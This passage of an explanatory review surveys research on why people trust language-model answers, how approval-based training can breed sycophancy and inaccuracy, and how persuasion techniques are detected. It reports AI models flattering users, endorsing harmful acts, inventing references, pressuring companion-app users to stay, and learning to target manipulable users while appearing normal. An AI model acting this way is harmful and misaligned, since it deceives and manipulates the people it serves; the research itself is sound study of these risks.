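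The norms prompt and the debaters make it unlikely that people respond only to the number of claims. The number could still account for a good part of the effect, especially for people who are not very interested in the issue.

### An experiment to separate the two

Researchers could learn more by varying the number of claims as well as the quality of the arguments. For each issue, they would collect many true claims and ask specialists, rather than ordinary readers, to sort them by whether they bear on the question. In the example of the town's water, the trial results would count as strong and the lorry's timetable as weak.

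A model would then give each participant either 5 or 25 claims, all strong or all weak. It would write the same number of words at the same speed in every case, using neutral explanation to fill the space when it had only five claims to make. Suppose 5 strong claims moved opinions by 6 points and 25 strong ones by 12. If 25 weak claims moved them by only 1 point, people would be responding to what the claims said. If 25 weak claims moved them by 9 points and 5 weak ones by 2, the number would be working largely as a cue. (These figures are invented.)

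By drawing each person's claims at random from the stock, the researchers could also see whether opinions shift a little with every strong claim or jump when someone sees the one that matters to them.

Finally, they could tell half the participants beforehand that a coin toss had decided which side the model would argue for, and that it had just as many claims ready for the other side. This would remove any reason to be impressed by the number of claims without changing the claims themselves. If 25 weak claims still persuaded these participants much more than 5 did, the number would be persuading them without giving them a reason. They could also ask these participants again a few weeks later, when they might remember that there had been a lot of evidence but have forgotten the coin toss.

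## Why people defer to what a language model says

In the persuasion experiments, the language model had a side to argue for, but people more often ask a model a question because they don't know the answer. In Li and Aral's *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), 85% of the American participants had used generative AI, most commonly to find information. Suppose a voter asks a chatbot whether the treated water is safe, and gets a confident reply with four paragraphs of explanation and a row of links. She probably doesn't know how often the chatbot is right about water chemistry, so she may judge the answer by how it looks.

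### Sounding sure

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people can judge a model's answers from its explanations. The researchers gave 301 Americans exam and trivia questions with answers from GPT-3.5, GPT-4o or Google's PaLM 2, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. Participants read the model's explanation but did not see the probability it had assigned to its answer.

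That probability distinguished right answers from wrong ones fairly well. If we pick one right and one wrong answer at random, the probability was higher for the right one about 75% of the time for GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, and 78% for GPT-4o. Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations had more confidence in the right one only about 59% or 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They also overestimated how often the models were right.

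In a second experiment, the explanations began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", and people had more confidence in the answers that sounded surer. We normally treat one another this way, and it works as long as speakers sound sure only when they have good grounds. But here the researchers had told the models how sure to sound, and each question appeared about equally often with each phrase, so the phrase didn't indicate whether the answer was right.

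Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at cases where the phrase happened to match the model's confidence. Participants were better at telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones in these cases, but they did not choose more right answers themselves. They could see when the model was unsure, but most didn't know enough about the subject to choose a better answer.

An AI's expressions of doubt are more useful to people who can look things up. In Kim, Liao and colleagues' *I'm Not Sure, But* (2024), 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions, using any source they liked. One group had no help from AI and got 74% right. The others also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, half of them wrong by design. People who saw only plainly stated answers got 64% right. When half of the AI's answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", people got 73% right. With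 impersonal phrases such as "There is uncertainty, but", they got 68% right, and the improvement over 64% could have been due to chance.

The phrases appeared on right and wrong answers alike, so participants couldn't have used them to tell which answers to doubt. They may have made people more careful in general. In an exploratory analysis, when the AI gave a wrong answer without a hedge, people in the "I'm not sure" group got about 44% of questions right, compared with 33% in the group that never saw a hedge.

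*Relying on the Unreliable* reports that language models seldom express doubt unprompted, and that people rely heavily on their answers with or without expressions of certainty. A plain statement may already sound confident. But when Li and Aral coloured passages in AI search results to show the model's confidence in them, participants trusted the results less, whether the colours marked high or low confidence. The colouring may have reminded them that the model could be wrong.

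### Explanations that add trust but not accuracy

Steyvers and colleagues also varied the length of the explanations. Long ones were typically 64 to 115 words and short ones 24 to 34. Some answers had no explanation, only a sentence such as "I am sure that the answer is A". People had more confidence in answers with longer explanations, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given a random pair of answers, one right and one wrong, they had more confidence in the right one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with none. These readers therefore used length as a cue, as Petty and Cacioppo's uninvolved students did.

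The photocopier experiment had suggested that an explanation might persuade people even if it gives no real reason. *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Malin Eiband and colleagues, 2019) applied this idea to software that gives advice about food. Thirty people received recommendations with real explanations, empty ones or none. The empty explanations seemed to produce about as much trust as the real ones, but the groups were so small that this result is only suggestive.

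Experiments with language models have since tested explanations that do have content, and measured whether people act on the answers. In Kim, Vaughan and colleagues' *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 people answered hard factual questions with help from a fictional model called Theta. An explanation raised the share of people who gave the same answer as Theta from 67% to 78% when Theta was right, and from 78% to 83% when it was wrong. Agreement with wrong answers was high because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. After an answer with an explanation, only 28% of people said they were likely to ask a follow-up question, compared with 65% to 71% after one without an explanation.

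Participants did notice some bad explanations. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. Most people still agreed with wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, but they did so less often (70% of the time) than when the explanations were consistent (83%). The contradictions may not account for the whole gap, because the two kinds of explanation came from different questions.

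In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict, from a few facts, whether a student would pass a class or whether someone earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, which was right about 70% of the time. Three quarters of them also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

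People followed the prediction more often when it came with a neutral explanation than when it came alone. The increase was less certain with the persuasive style and seemed smaller still with the extreme style, perhaps because it sounded exaggerated. No style made people more accurate. An exploratory analysis suggested this was because much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions. GPT-4o could probably have written an equally plausible explanation for the opposite prediction.

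None of these experiments varied technical vocabulary by itself, but Weisberg's work on irrelevant neuroscience gives some reason to expect that a model's jargon would impress readers who don't know the field.

### Links that few people open

Citations give readers something to check, and in Kim and colleagues' experiment with Theta they helped more than length did. Adding links to an unexplained answer raised agreement from 67% to 73% when the answer was right, and lowered it from 78% to 68% when the answer was wrong. Yet 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When Theta was wrong and had supplied links, people got the question right 37% of the time if they opened one and 24% if they didn't. Those who opened links may have been more careful to begin with. The links were also mostly accurate and relevant, so they were worth opening.

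Models sometimes give bad references. Li and Aral added references to some AI search results. Some of the references were valid, and others were broken or invented. People trusted results with references more than those without, and it made no difference whether the references were valid.

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 participants asked ChatGPT their own questions and rated how much they trusted each answer. Each answer had zero, one or five citations. For some participants, the researchers took the citations at random from those for other people's questions. Participants trusted answers with citations more, and one citation raised trust as much as five. According to the abstract, even random citations increased trust. However, participants trusted answers with random citations less than answers with valid ones, and after checking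 a random citation, they trusted the answer no more than one without citations. They checked citations for only about 10% of the answers that had them, although hovering over a citation number showed the web address.

The two experiments may have had different results because the bad references were easier to spot in one than in the other. Readers can see right away that a web address is about an unrelated subject, but they have to look for the article to discover that a reference on the right subject was invented.

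Readers may have a reason to trust an answer more when it includes links, even if they don't open them, because people who cite sources usually expect somebody to check them and would be embarrassed if the sources didn't exist. But the risk of embarrassment doesn't deter a language model from making up a reference.

### The same words from a machine or an expert

People might defer to a language model because its text contains confident phrases, explanations and links. They might also defer because the text comes from a machine, for instance if they think a computer has no personal interest in the answer. Researchers can test whether the source matters as Hovland and Weiss did, by changing only the named author.

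Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, tested whether a message persuades people less when they are told an AI wrote it. The study used 1,601 Americans and messages that GPT-4o had written about four policies, such as paying college athletes. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and told a third group nothing about the author. On average, the messages moved support for the policies by 9.7 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label made the message 1.0 point less persuasive than the human label and 0.1 points more persuasive than no label, and either difference could easily be due to chance.

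The AI label did not increase persuasion on policy questions, which suggests that people don't generally think machines are more impartial than human experts, though a few may. Among older participants, the AI label reduced persuasion by about 3 points compared with the human label.

The experiment could have missed a difference of a point or two. It also tested a flattering label, "expert AI model", on messages full of evidence and expert endorsements. A message that relied on personal experience might lose more of its persuasive effect if readers learned that a machine had written it.

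Whether a speaker is labeled an AI or a human seems to matter little in conversation too. In *Dialogues with Large Language Models Reduce Conspiracy Beliefs Even When the AI Is Perceived as Human* (2025), Esther Boissin and colleagues had a model argue against people's conspiracy theories and other unfounded beliefs. They told some participants they were talking to an AI and others that it was a human expert. The conversations weakened the beliefs in both groups, with no significant difference between the groups.

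In other experiments, people rated AI less favourably than other sources. Li and Aral showed 4,927 Americans the same information as either AI search results or traditional ones, and people trusted the AI version less. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes several more. In one, people rated an adviser as less competent when they knew it was an AI, but rated the advice just as highly and were as willing to use it. In another, people preferred vaccine messages from human authorities such as the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) to messages labelled as AI-written. In a third, people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labelled as coming from an AI, especially when the alternative was a human expert. But when people did not know who had written some legal advice, they were more willing to act on a language model's advice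 than on a lawyer's.

Some of these results conflict only because the researchers measured different things. People can think less of an adviser without thinking less of the advice, and they can call an argument unpersuasive after it has changed their minds. But different measures don't explain why Li and Aral found a penalty and Gallegos and colleagues did not. Both teams asked about accuracy and willingness to share, and Gallegos and colleagues found no difference on either.

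The source that AI is compared with probably matters too. Li and Aral compared AI with traditional web search, which people have used for years, and the CDC is a well-known authority on vaccines. An unnamed policy expert has less of a reputation to lend to a message about college athletes. Li and Aral also had about three times as many participants, so they could detect smaller differences.

In most of the label experiments, the same text did about as well or better when it was attributed to a human instead of a language model. This gives little support to the idea that people follow language models mainly because they revere machines. The text's content and appearance seem to matter more.

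### How much of the trust is earned

It is often sensible to trust a language model, because models are often right. But a reader also needs to know which answers to doubt. Suppose a model answers 100 questions about a town's water and gets 80 right. Three readers each have time to check 20 answers in a reliable reference book. (These figures are invented.)

| Reader | Confidence in the model's answers | Answers she checks | Right answers at the end |
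|---|---|---|---|
| Dora | 95% in every answer | None | 80 |
| Emma | 80% in every answer | 20 at random | 84 on average |
| Fay | 90% in 80 answers, 40% in the other 20 | The 20 she doubts | 92 |

Dora is overconfident by 15 percentage points, so she sees no need to check anything. Emma is calibrated, meaning her confidence matches how often the model is right. But she can't tell right answers from wrong ones, so her 20 checks catch only about 4 of the 20 mistakes. Fay is calibrated too, because 72 of the 80 answers she trusts are right (90%), as are 8 of the 20 she doubts (40%). She checks the 20 she doubts, which are the most likely to be wrong, and catches 12 mistakes.

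Emma would score 50% and Fay 75% on the measure that Steyvers and colleagues used, counting ties as half. Real participants scored about 59%, closer to Emma than to Fay, while the models' own confidence did about as well as Fay. That confidence could have helped readers choose which answers to check, but the models' ordinary explanations conveyed little of it. If a model hedged at random, as in the medical experiment, a reader who checked only the hedged answers would catch no more mistakes than Emma.

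Kim and colleagues' medical experiment suggests that a model has to be right roughly 75% of the time before deferring to it improves people's overall accuracy. When the AI was right, people who saw its plain answers got 88.5% of questions right, compared with 77.9% for people without AI. When it was wrong, they got 33.0% right, compared with 64.7%. One likely reason they did worse when the AI was wrong is that they searched less for themselves. About 93% of the answers people gave without AI drew on their own internet searches, compared with 19% of the answers given with it.

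In the experiment, the AI was wrong half the time, so access to it did more harm than good. If people's success rates when the AI was right and when it was wrong stayed the same, access would start to help once the AI was right about 75% of the time. With an AI that was right 90% of the time, people would get about 83% of questions right, compared with 77% without it. These estimates are rough because they come from only eight questions, and the ones the AI got wrong may have been harder.

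GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 are old models, and newer ones make fewer mistakes. Readers who defer to newer models will therefore be right more often, but if they have stopped checking, they will miss more of the mistakes that remain.

More hedging might help, but companies may be reluctant to encourage it. In the medical experiment, people who saw "I'm not sure, but" gave more correct answers than those who saw no hedges. They were also less willing to use the system (2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25).

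## How training can favour flattery and emotional pressure

In Kim and colleagues' medical experiment, people were more willing to use the AI when it didn't hedge, but they also made more mistakes. A developer who kept the version people were more willing to use would have chosen the one that led to more mistakes. Something similar can happen in post-training, when a model learns to write more like its highest-scoring answers.

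### How a style wins

Call the user's message *x*. The model writes several possible replies, *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, and each receives a score, *s*(*x*, *y*). Besides approval or a change of opinion, the score might measure how long a user goes on chatting. The selection rule picks the winner, *w*:

*w* = the reply *y*ᵢ with the highest *s*(*x*, *y*ᵢ)

Training then makes the model more likely to write *w* in answer to *x*. In a simple version, developers adjust the model to reduce −log P(*w* | *x*), where P(*w* | *x*) is the probability that the model writes *w* in answer to *x*. The adjustment also affects its replies to other messages, so if the winning replies tend to be warm, those replies become warmer too.

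Suppose the resident tells a chatbot that she has accused a councillor of poisoning children, and asks whether she was right. The model writes three replies, each containing ten factual claims. Raters give up to five points for tone and up to five for accuracy, taking off one point for each false claim they find. A rater who doesn't check the facts finds no false claims and gives all five points for accuracy. (These figures are invented.)

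| Reply | False claims | Points for tone | Score if nobody checks | Score if a quarter of raters check | Score if everyone checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain: the evidence doesn't support the accusation | 1 | 2 | 7 | 6.75 | 6 |
| Confident: the chemical is certainly dangerous | 3 | 3 | 8 | 7.25 | 5 |
| Warm: she was brave to protect the children | 4 | 4 | 9 | 8 | 5 |

If a share *q* of the raters check the facts, the plain reply averages 7 − *q* points and the warm one averages 9 − 4*q*. The warm reply therefore scores higher unless at least two thirds of the raters check, even though it contains four times as many false claims.

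Repeated training can turn a rare style into the normal one. Suppose 10% of a model's replies are warm, it writes two candidates each time, and a warm reply always beats one that isn't. The winner is warm whenever at least one candidate is, so 19% of winners are warm (1 − 0.9²). If the model learns to imitate the winners exactly, 19% of its replies will be warm in the next round, then 34%, 57%, 81% and 97%. Real preferences are weaker and training is less exact, so the change would normally be slower.

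Nobody in this example meant to mislead the resident, since the raters marked honestly and the developer wanted good answers. Under Gorin's later proposal, this isn't manipulation because the failure to track reasons isn't deliberate, at least until the developer notices it and keeps using the same score. But the resident is no better off, because a model with this style would have called her brave whatever she had accused the councillor of.

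Selection can also work without training. A campaign could ask a model for 200 versions of a leaflet, show each one to a few hundred people online, and print the version that wins the most support, without knowing why it works. Hackenburg and colleagues did something similar when they used a reward model to choose among replies. Advertisers compared wordings long before language models existed, but they had to pay someone to write each version.

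### Approval and flattery

A model is sycophantic if it tends to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy. Researchers suspected early on that human approval was part of the cause. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2024) examined pairs of answers that people had compared for training data. Other things being equal, people tended to prefer the answer that matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written answer that repeated a user's mistake over a correct one.

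Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained models directly on the approval of simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2025), and the models became manipulative. Even when only 2% of the simulated users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving normally with everyone else, so a developer who tested an average conversation could have missed the problem.

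The largest recent study of flattery, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), looks at personal advice. It compared replies from 11 models with human judgements, using 3,027 requests for advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose readers had decided that the writer was in the wrong, and 6,560 statements about harmful, deceptive or illegal acts. On average, the models endorsed what users had done 49% more often than people did. They took the writer's side in 51% of the Reddit posts and endorsed 47% of the harmful acts.

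The Decoder describes one of the Reddit cases, in which someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins. The most popular human reply explained that visitors to such parks should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o praised the poster's wish to clean up and called it unfortunate that the park had no bins.

The Reddit comparison is a little unfair to the models. The researchers chose posts in which readers had condemned the writer, so the human rate of endorsement was zero by design. Reddit readers may also be unusually severe, although the researchers got similar results with judgements from paid online raters.

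Cheng and colleagues then tested the effects of flattery in three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined that they had behaved in a way Reddit readers had condemned, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a model for eight turns. On a seven-point scale, those who talked to a flattering model rated themselves about one point higher on being in the right than those who talked to a critical one. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise make amends. The effects were larger for the imagined quarrels. When participants wrote a letter to the other person, 50% of those who had received flattering replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

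These experiments had no neutral group, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism. Hovland and Weiss had the same problem with Oppenheimer and *Pravda*. In a preprint with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) say that for the real quarrels they asked participants for ambiguous and fairly minor conflicts, partly to avoid upsetting them. Some participants may have been in the right, and a model that told them so would have been correct.

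In one of the experiments with imagined quarrels, the researchers also varied the tone of the replies. A warm, human-sounding tone had no detectable effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. People were responding to what the reply said about their behaviour. Participants often called the flattering models "objective" or "fair", so many seem to have deferred to what they thought was an impartial opinion.

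In the live conversations, people also rated the quality of the flattering replies 9% higher and their own willingness to come back for similar advice 13% higher, and they trusted the flattering model more. Developers who train on ratings like these should expect more flattery, because the selection rule takes the highest score even when the advantage is only 9%.

This is still an inference, since Cheng and colleagues tested finished models and did not train any on their participants' ratings. A model can also learn flattery from its initial training text, in which people often agree with one another out of politeness.

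### Warmth and mistakes

In the example of the three replies, we assumed that the warm one was less accurate. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, found that warmer models can indeed make more mistakes. They took 3,667 ChatGPT replies from conversations with people and told GPT-4o to make them warmer without changing the facts. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten replies.

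The warm models made more mistakes on questions about general knowledge, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. When questions included no personal details, their error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher on average, with the largest increase (8.6 points) on medical questions. The abstract gives a much higher range of 10 to 30 points. The Oxford Internet Institute's page about the study (2026) gives the example of someone asking whether coughing can prevent a heart attack. Most models answer that this is a hoax, but a warm one described coughing as "an interesting response".

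The gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and was about 11 points when the user stated a wrong answer and asked the model about it. In one example, a user who feels down says he thinks the Earth is flat. The original model corrects him, while the warm one says it is sorry he feels that way and tells him he is right.

Any extra training can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues checked for this. Four of the five warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, and all five refused harmful requests about as often. The warm replies were shorter, but this explained little of the gap in errors. In the most useful check, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. The effect on error rates ranged from a rise of 3 points to a fall of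 13. Instructing models to be warm, without training them, also tended to reduce accuracy, but by a smaller amount and not as consistently.

The experiment suggests that training a model to be warmer may also make it more likely to accept false claims. This happened to the models trained on GPT-4o's warm rewrites, even though GPT-4o had instructions to keep every fact. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people often soften the truth to spare someone's feelings, and that the models may have learned to do this along with the warmth. The experiment doesn't show that approval makes models warmer, because nobody rated the warm replies.

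Cheng and colleagues' finding suggests that a warm tone may have little effect on a reader's judgement if the content stays the same. But a company that trains a model to sound warmer may also change the content without meaning to.

### Time spent, and the goodbye

Some companies have more reason to care about how long users stay than about how highly they rate an answer. Companion apps, for example, offer users an artificial friend or partner and earn money from subscriptions, advertising and extra purchases, so they generally benefit from longer conversations.

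De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied what happens when a user tries to leave. They had GPT-4o play the user on six apps, exchanging four messages with the companion and then saying goodbye. It did this 200 times on each app, and two of the researchers classified the companions' answers.

On five of the apps, 37.4% of the answers put emotional pressure on the user to stay. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz, with Replika at 31%. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Others were to hint that the user would miss something, or to imply that leaving would hurt the companion. The sixth app, a wellness service called Flourish, used none of these tactics in 200 goodbyes.

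We don't know how these answers arose. The companies may have trained their models to keep people talking, but a model could also have learned to sound clingy from romantic fiction. On three of the apps, the researchers chose from the popular characters shown on screen. If users spend more time with possessive characters, those characters may become popular and reach more people, even without training that favours them. Flourish shows that a companion app can avoid such pressure, but it differs from the others in both its purpose and how it makes money, so we can't tell which difference matters.

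De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether the pressure works. After chatting with a companion for 15 minutes, 1,161 people had to send a goodbye, and the companion replied with one of six messages chosen at random. They could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange ending with one of these messages or a plainer, neutral one, and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

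| Companion's reply to the goodbye | Average extra time | Average extra messages | Intention to stop using the app (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A neutral goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| It wants to say one more thing | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| It grabs the user's arm and forbids them to go | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| It demands an answer before the user leaves | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| It complains that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
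| It says that it exists only for the user and needs them | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

All five kinds of pressure kept people longer, though by less than a minute and a half on average. Statistical analysis linked the extra messages mostly to curiosity and anger, not to enjoyment or guilt. Guilt may require a longer relationship than people could form in 15 minutes. Many people who kept writing were trying to leave politely. Among 250 of those who sent at least one more message, about three quarters repeated that they were going.

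The hint about one more thing was the most effective tactic, but it is also the hardest to condemn. A friend might say the same when leaving, and the natural reply is "What is it?" A neutral goodbye doesn't invite a reply, so part of the difference comes simply from the hint inviting one. The participants also hadn't really decided to leave, since the researchers told them when to say goodbye. The hint becomes objectionable if the companion has nothing more to say and uses it only to delay the user, because then there is nothing for the user to be curious about.

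The last column shows why selection might favour the hint. If a company scored replies only by time spent, it would keep all five kinds of pressure. If it also took off points for angry customers, it would probably drop the arm-grabbing and the pleas of need. But it would still keep the hint, which did not raise people's intention to quit or to complain to others.

A model can influence people without such well-chosen lines. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), Sabour and colleagues had 233 people discuss hypothetical decisions, such as what to buy or how to handle a conflict, with an AI system. One version of the system tried to benefit the user, another secretly aimed to steer the user towards a worse option, and a third had the same kind of aim and a set of established psychological tactics to choose from.

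People who talked to a system with a hidden aim were much more likely than those who talked to the helpful system to rate the option it favoured above the best one. In the financial decisions, the odds of doing so were 5.2 times as high with the hidden aim alone and 8.0 times as high with the added tactics. In the emotional decisions, they were 5.5 and 5.7 times as high. For example, if 20% of people made the worse choice with the helpful system (odds of 1 to 4), odds 5.2 times as high would mean that about 57% did.

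The researchers found no clear evidence that the tactics helped overall, but with so few participants they could have missed a moderate advantage. Still, the result suggests that a system with the wrong aim can do harm without expert tactics. The researchers gave the system its aim, though, so the experiment did not test whether training would produce such an aim. They call their findings preliminary because the decisions were imaginary and low-stakes.

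### Competing for customers and votes

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, ran the selection process from start to finish. They used two small models that anyone can download, one Qwen and one Llama, to write sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles.

For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote two messages. Twenty simulated readers, all played by GPT-4o-mini with different personalities, commented on both and chose one. The researchers then trained the model on the message most readers chose, using the same −log P rule as above. In a second version of the training, the model also learned to predict the readers' comments. The models had instructions to stay truthful throughout.

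The training made the models somewhat more successful. For example, the Llama model's sales pitches beat those of its untrained version in about 56% of comparisons. GPT-4o then checked the messages for harmful content. The table shows the percentage of messages it flagged before and after the version of the training that used readers' comments.

| Harmful content | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
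|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

Nine of the ten rates rose. El and Zou report the changes in their abstract as relative increases, which makes them look larger. The 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, for instance, amounts to about three more posts in every hundred. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in misrepresentation, but the gain comes from one version of the training and the rise from the other. In the version with the 6.3% gain, misrepresentation rose by 5.7%.

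It is also uncertain whether the harmful content caused the wins. The Qwen model's sales pitches hardly improved in the simpler version of the training, yet misrepresentation rose from 0.9% to 1.4%. Perhaps the extra training made the model slightly less accurate, regardless of what readers preferred. The Llama model's posts became more popular while containing less disinformation, so success with these readers did not require it.

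Using GPT-4o-mini to simulate readers is another weakness, because its choices may differ from people's. El and Zou checked this for the Llama model's sales pitches by asking people which of two descriptions would make them more likely to buy. People chose the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56%, very close to the simulated result. This supports using the simulation as a guide to what sells, at least for one model and one task. We can't tell from this result whether people chose the trained model's version because of its false claims.

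### When the score favours something else

Selection for persuasion can favour factual claims over emotional pressure, as it did in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. But people who have agreed to discuss politics may want facts, while a lonely person talking to an AI companion may respond to something other than facts.

Training a model to favour the more persuasive of two arguments may not add much either. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (October 2026), Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues compared several stages of training on a small Llama model. They first trained it on conspiracy websites, mainly because it had refused to write persuasive text. They then trained it to imitate persuasive arguments. Finally, they gave it pairs of arguments for the same claim and trained it to favour the one that had changed readers' opinions more.

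The researchers had 835 Americans read texts on ten political issues, with most texts tailored to the reader. Training on persuasive arguments made the model 0.30 standard deviations more persuasive than training on conspiracy websites alone. The final training stage, which is closest to the selection rule, added only 0.03, which could easily be chance.

This is weak evidence that selection is harmless. The pairs came from the same collection of arguments used in the previous stage, so the model may have had little left to learn from them. The researchers did not preregister the study, and they point out that failing to find a difference doesn't prove there is none. In the same experiment, GPT-4's tailored arguments did no better than a neutral text, which is hard to reconcile with the much larger effects in other studies. The researchers measured only how far opinions moved, so we don't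 know whether any stage made the texts more emotional.

Developers can also train against flattery, and their written rules for their models discourage it. Ibrahim and colleagues mention that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too sycophantic. OpenAI later explained that it had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the signals that limited flattery. Users' approval seems to have pushed the model towards flattery, as the selection rule predicts, but OpenAI noticed within days and reversed the change. Flattery that grew more slowly might have been harder to notice.

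Warmth is sometimes what a user needs. Someone whose father has just died may want comfort more than information, and "I'm so sorry" contains nothing false. De Freitas and colleagues note that in earlier research, companion apps relieved loneliness, mainly because users felt heard. A rater who prefers a kind reply in such a case is judging it well. Kindness becomes a problem when the model offers comfort through a claim it would have made whether or not it was true, such as telling a grieving son that he couldn't have done anything differently.

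Ibrahim and colleagues therefore suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training models on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as a good therapist's replies. If a developer paid specialists to check all the claims in the three example replies, the plain reply would win. A chemist can check what a chatbot says about the water, but it is much harder to find someone who can check whether a user was right to stop speaking to her sister when the model has heard only her side.

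## Detecting, resisting and regulating persuasion without reasons

Checking every claim in a persuasive message takes time and often a specialist. Some researchers have therefore built programs that look for persuasive techniques in the wording, which takes seconds and requires no knowledge of the message's subject.

### Labelling the techniques

A program of this kind usually learns from texts that people have labelled by hand. For the competition described in *SemEval-2020 Task 11* (Da San Martino, Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues, 2020), six professional annotators read 536 news articles and marked the passages that used techniques from a list. The list included loaded language, defined as words with strong emotional implications, and appeals to fear, which build support for an idea by making people anxious about the alternative. It also included appeals to authority, which present a claim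 as true simply because an expert, even a real one, supports it, without other evidence.

Two annotators read each article separately, then met with a third person to settle their differences. They marked 8,981 passages, most often as loaded language. The individual annotators' agreement with the final version was about 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement, so even professional annotators often disagree about how to label passages.

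In one part of the competition, programs had to name the technique used in a marked passage. The winning program was right 62% of the time. Its F1 score was 0.77 for loaded language and 0.45 for appeals to fear. F1 combines the share of a program's labels that are right with the share of the marked passages it finds, and a perfect score is 1.

*ProBel* (Kmainasi, Shahroor and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on a much larger collection of Arabic and English texts covering 23 techniques. The table gives F1 scores for the English news sentences. The last row is a small Qwen model that the researchers trained on their own labelled examples.

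| System | Does the sentence use any technique? | Which words, and which technique? |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.47 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5 | 0.66 | 0.20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.66 | 0.22 |
| Trained Qwen model | 0.74 | 0.24 |

The trained model scored 0.44 at recognising loaded language in a sentence but only 0.12 for appeals to fear or prejudice. It scored zero for ten of the eleven rarest techniques. Newer commercial models may do better, but the labels limit how meaningful any score can be, since the English annotators' agreement with the final labels was only 0.54.

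Detection scores also depend heavily on how researchers define the task. *When Agents Persuade* (2026) reports that its detector's F1 score rose from 0.30 to 0.82 when the detector only had to classify whether a sentence used a given technique, rather than locate the exact phrase.

Some tools for people who verify news already include such detectors. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) describes one that highlights suspect sentences and lets the user adjust the confidence threshold for highlighting. Across 23 techniques and nine languages, its average F1 was about 0.24 when every technique counted equally, and 0.42 when common techniques counted for more.

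### What a highlighted sentence leaves open

Even a detector that made no mistakes would highlight a great deal of ordinary politics. Piskorski, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026), in *A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages*, found at least one persuasion technique in 50% of the sentences they labelled from Bulgarian parliamentary debates and 46% of those from Polish debates. Da San Martino and colleagues illustrate repetition with Martin Luther King's "I have a dream", and name-calling with the World Health Organization's description of the coronavirus as "Public Enemy Number 1".

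They deliberately chose techniques that annotators could recognise without looking anything up. This made the labelling practical, but it means annotators mark an appeal to fear without checking whether the danger is real. The true warning about lead and the bottled-water seller's false one would therefore get the same labels.

Calm techniques are also harder to spot. Piskorski and colleagues' annotators had the most trouble with techniques such as false equivalence, slight distortions of an opponent's position and deliberate vagueness, where a reader has to notice what is missing. A detector trained on such labels will probably be better at catching heated language than calm attempts to mislead.

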